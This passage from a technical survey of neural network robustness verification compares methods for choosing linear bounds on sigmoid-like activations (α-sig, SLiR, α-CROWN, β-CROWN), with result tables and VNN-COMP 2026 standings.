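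Their complete verifier was about 30 times as fast as basic branch-and-bound with linear programs, and up to three times as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time. Parallel hardware and splitting several neurons at once also contributed to these speedups, so they don't measure the value of better slopes alone.

### Two studies of sigmoid lines

Two studies from 2024 changed how the search describes a sigmoid's lines. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived a formula for the intercept. The sigmoid has slope a at the two points

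z = ± arcosh(1/(2a) − 1).

Upper lines touch the curve at the positive point and lower lines at the negative one. In both cases the intercept is σ(z) − az, where z is the point where the line touches. For a = 0.173, the positive point is 1.25, which gives the least-area upper line from the earlier example on [−1, 3.5]. A verifier can then adjust slopes directly, within limits it computes beforehand for each neuron.

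Chevalier and colleagues tested this method, α-sig, on random networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. They ran α-sig and α-CROWN for 300 steps each and compared the resulting lower bounds on the sum of the outputs. α-sig gave the tighter bound on 18 of 30 networks in one set, where some networks had smaller weights than others, and on 24 of 30 in another set, where the weights were consistently large. Its bound was tighter on every network with layers of 500 or 1,000 neurons, but by about 1% or less. On some small networks the bounds differed much more, in either direction, and α-sig's worst result was 33% looser than α-CROWN's.

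Chevalier and colleagues attribute the losses with smaller weights to the pre-activation intervals. α-sig took its intervals from interval arithmetic and never updated them, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. So an optimal line for an unnecessarily wide interval can be worse than a less carefully chosen line for a narrow one.

They also found α-sig to be 8 to 360 times as fast as α-CROWN. The lower figure is more informative, because α-CROWN took about 38 seconds whether the layers had 5 neurons or 100, which suggests that most of that time was fixed overhead. On layers of 1,000 neurons, α-sig took 10 seconds and α-CROWN took 83.

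In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched a far smaller family of bounds. Two numbers, shared by the whole network, determine the tangent points. One is a starting point, and the other is a multiplier that their method applies repeatedly until the line is sound, so neurons with different intervals can end up with different lines. For each image, a general tuning program called SMAC tried 150 pairs and kept the one that gave the best output bound.

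König and colleagues used three sigmoid networks and one tanh network, with 100 images and four values of ε for each. The average output bound improved by a mean of 25% across the 16 combinations of network and ε, but one combination improved by 184%, from −15.6 to −5.5, and the other 15 improved by an average of 14%. They divide each improvement by the new bound rather than the old one, so the 184% improvement moved the bound 65% of the way to zero.

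Across all 1,600 combinations of image, network and ε, the number of proofs rose from 252 to 260. Many of the bounds were so far below zero that even a large improvement couldn't complete a proof.

The baseline for the sigmoid networks already included slope optimisation, but the two numbers chosen by SMAC still improved the average bound by at least 6% in nine of the 12 settings. Gradient descent with many adjustable slopes had evidently not found the best available lines.

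### SLiR: from least area to the best output

Kern and colleagues designed SLiR to optimise slopes for almost any activation function of one input. LinSyn and SOL must prove a line sound again whenever it changes, which would take too long inside an optimisation loop. SLiR avoids this by setting the intercept of an upper line with slope a to the maximum of σ(z) − az over the interval, and that of a lower line to the minimum. The line is then sound for every slope, and it always touches the function or an approximation of it.

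For functions such as sigmoid, tanh and ELU, a formula gives the points where the function has slope a. SLiR compares those points with the two ends of the interval and takes the maximum. For GELU and other functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses the function between two chains of straight segments once, before optimising the slope, and uses a Lipschitz constant to prove that the chains are sound. It then needs to check only the ends of the segments to find an intercept. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for functions whose relaxations take 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

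SLiR chooses its starting slopes by gradient descent on the area between the two lines, with 100 steps. It then takes 20 steps for each lower and upper output bound. During these steps, it restricts every slope to the undominated range from a_min to a_max and writes it as

a = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·sigmoid(θ),

where θ can be any number. The sigmoid here only keeps the slope within its range, whatever the network's own activation function. This matters because the range can be very narrow. In one example with Log-Log it runs from 0.057 to 0.125, so changing the slope itself by 0.05 would cross most of it.

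The tests used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the example-guided study, including ones with AtanSq, which is arctan(z)² − z. The perturbations were again 8/255 and 1/255. The table shows how many of 100 images SLiR certified with its least-area starting lines and after optimisation. The limit is the number of correctly classified images for which an attack found no counterexample. (Misclassified images stay in the total of 100, which makes the CIFAR-10 counts lower than the earlier percentages for the same networks.)

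| Activation | MNIST, least area | MNIST, optimised | Limit | CIFAR-10, least area | CIFAR-10, optimised | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 18 | 25 | 88 | 15 | 16 | 59 |
| GELU | 72 | 75 | 92 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| LiSHT | 81 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Log-Log | 23 | 32 | 85 | 26 | 28 | 39 |
| Mish | 63 | 66 | 92 | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| Swish | 76 | 76 | 86 | 23 | 23 | 61 |
| Total | 333 | 360 | 538 | 103 | 108 | 335 |
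| Time (s) | 4,287 | 36,459 | | 3,273 | 107,574 | |

On MNIST, optimisation certified 8% more images but took 8.5 times as long. On CIFAR-10, it certified 5% more but took 33 times as long. Each additional proof took about 20 minutes of computation on MNIST and almost six hours on CIFAR-10.

The gains varied widely between functions. Log-Log and AtanSq gained 39% on MNIST, while Swish gained nothing, even though ten more Swish images might have been provable. Kern and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 gained less because its pre-activation intervals were narrower, which leaves a smaller range of slopes to choose from. This is plausible, since the perturbation was smaller on CIFAR-10.

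The starting lines appear to have close to the least possible area between them. On the three MNIST networks that SOL also supports, SLiR's initial count was within one image of SOL's.

The gains depend on how well the optimiser works. When Kern and colleagues adjusted the slopes directly instead of through θ, the MNIST total rose only from 333 to 346, and Log-Log rose from 23 to 24 instead of 32. When they allowed every slope the activation function has on the interval, including dominated ones, the final total was 340. A longer or better search might therefore improve on SLiR's 20-step results.

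The quantity that SLiR optimises may also limit the gain. When several inequalities must hold, SLiR improves the sum of their bounds, but a proof of robustness requires every difference between the correct score and another score to be positive. A step can raise the sum by improving only differences that are already positive.

### The starting lines and the family searched

Kern and colleagues also ran α-CROWN on these networks. α-CROWN has a custom relaxation for GELU but breaks most of the other functions into simpler pieces. It failed with a numerical error on Log-Log. On the other five MNIST networks, SLiR's unoptimised lines certified far more than α-CROWN's optimised ones:

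| Activation | SLiR, least area only | α-CROWN, start | α-CROWN, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | 72 | 64 | 70 |
| LiSHT | 81 | 0 | 9 |
| Mish | 63 | 0 | 6 |
| Swish | 76 | 34 | 47 |
| Total | 310 | 99 | 135 |
| Time (s) | 3,979 | 78 | 32,112 |

On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, the unoptimised least-area lines certified 77 images and optimised α-CROWN certified 23. Optimising the output therefore did not make up for bounding the whole function less well.

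Part of the reason is that optimisation can only choose among the lines available to it. In the earlier example of Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], both lower McCormick planes have height −0.25 at the centre of their box, and the sigmoid's best lower line, the chord, passes through that centre. The sigmoid's upper lines give a lower result. So no choice of slopes or mixture of the two planes can raise the combined line above −0.25 at z = 2, where the least-area line for Swish as a whole has height 1.76.

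The results are very different when both verifiers bound the whole function. Kern and colleagues tested this on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using SLiR's exact formulas for the intercepts:

| Activation | α-CROWN, start | α-CROWN, optimised | SLiR, start | SLiR, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Tanh | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |

α-CROWN's starting lines for tanh can be quite loose. In one example they enclose an area of 7.5, compared with 4.5 for SLiR's. This probably explains its lower initial count, but optimisation removed nearly all of the difference. A poor start therefore matters much less if the search can reach good lines from it.

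The GELU result is harder to interpret. α-CROWN bounds GELU as a whole, yet its optimised lines certified two fewer images than SLiR's unoptimised ones. α-CROWN's search may have started too far from good lines to reach them in the steps allowed, or its relaxation may exclude some of them. Starting SLiR's search from α-CROWN's lines would help distinguish these explanations, but Kern and colleagues don't report such a test.

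Computing least-area lines accurately can also matter more than optimisation. The example-guided method also aims for least area, but on MNIST it completes only 28 proofs with Mish and 11 with LiSHT, while SLiR completes 63 and 81 before optimisation. Kern and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the example-guided method's shared corrections and inaccurate tangent points.

These comparisons cover a narrow range of conditions. The convolutional networks have a few thousand neurons, each dataset was tested at only one perturbation size, and each network was tested on at most 100 images. All the programs ran on four processor cores, but α-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, so the increase in running time could be much smaller in normal use. None of the tests included case splitting, which could verify many of the remaining images and might change how much a better initial bound helps.

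### How current verifiers combine the methods

Leading verifiers choose bounds by a local rule first, then optimise them for the network's output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as running α-CROWN first and turning to branch-and-bound only if the resulting bounds are too loose. α-CROWN starts from slopes chosen by a local rule.

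*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced another set of adjustable numbers for branch-and-bound. Suppose the verifier splits the two-neuron example at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, h₁ equals x and the output is 0.5x + 0.2. But minimising this over the original range, [−1, 1.5], still gives −0.3, because the range includes negative inputs. To account for the split, the verifier subtracts βx for some β ≥ 0. This can't raise the expression when x ≥ 0, so the bound stays sound, and β = 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0.2. When x ≤ 0, the output is 0.2 − 0.5x, and adding 0.5x also gives 0.2.

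In this small network, the verifier could shorten the input range instead. For a neuron deeper in a network, the sign of the pre-activation depends on many inputs, and no smaller box describes the case exactly. The β term still works because back-substitution carries it to the input along with the other terms. α,β-CROWN then adjusts the slopes and the β values together by gradient descent, without solving a linear program for each case.

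Splitting also makes any one line matter less. Halving the interval of a smooth function cuts the largest gap left by its best bounding lines to roughly a quarter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the verifier for control systems, notes that coarse bounds are enough once the pieces of the input region are very small. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once, so computing time can be used either to find better lines for each piece or to process more pieces.

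*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for complete systems. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It combines slope optimisation and splitting with cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming. Vibecheck came second. It also combines slope optimisation for ReLU with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT, which is built on zonotopes and case splitting, came third.

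One entrant, SuperSimple, comes close to testing slope optimisation without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN's fixed lines, then tries α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the question. It finished ninth of 13, running on a machine without a graphics processor. It attempted every benchmark, while several lower-ranked programs attempted only some, so its rank partly reflects how many kinds of network it could handle.
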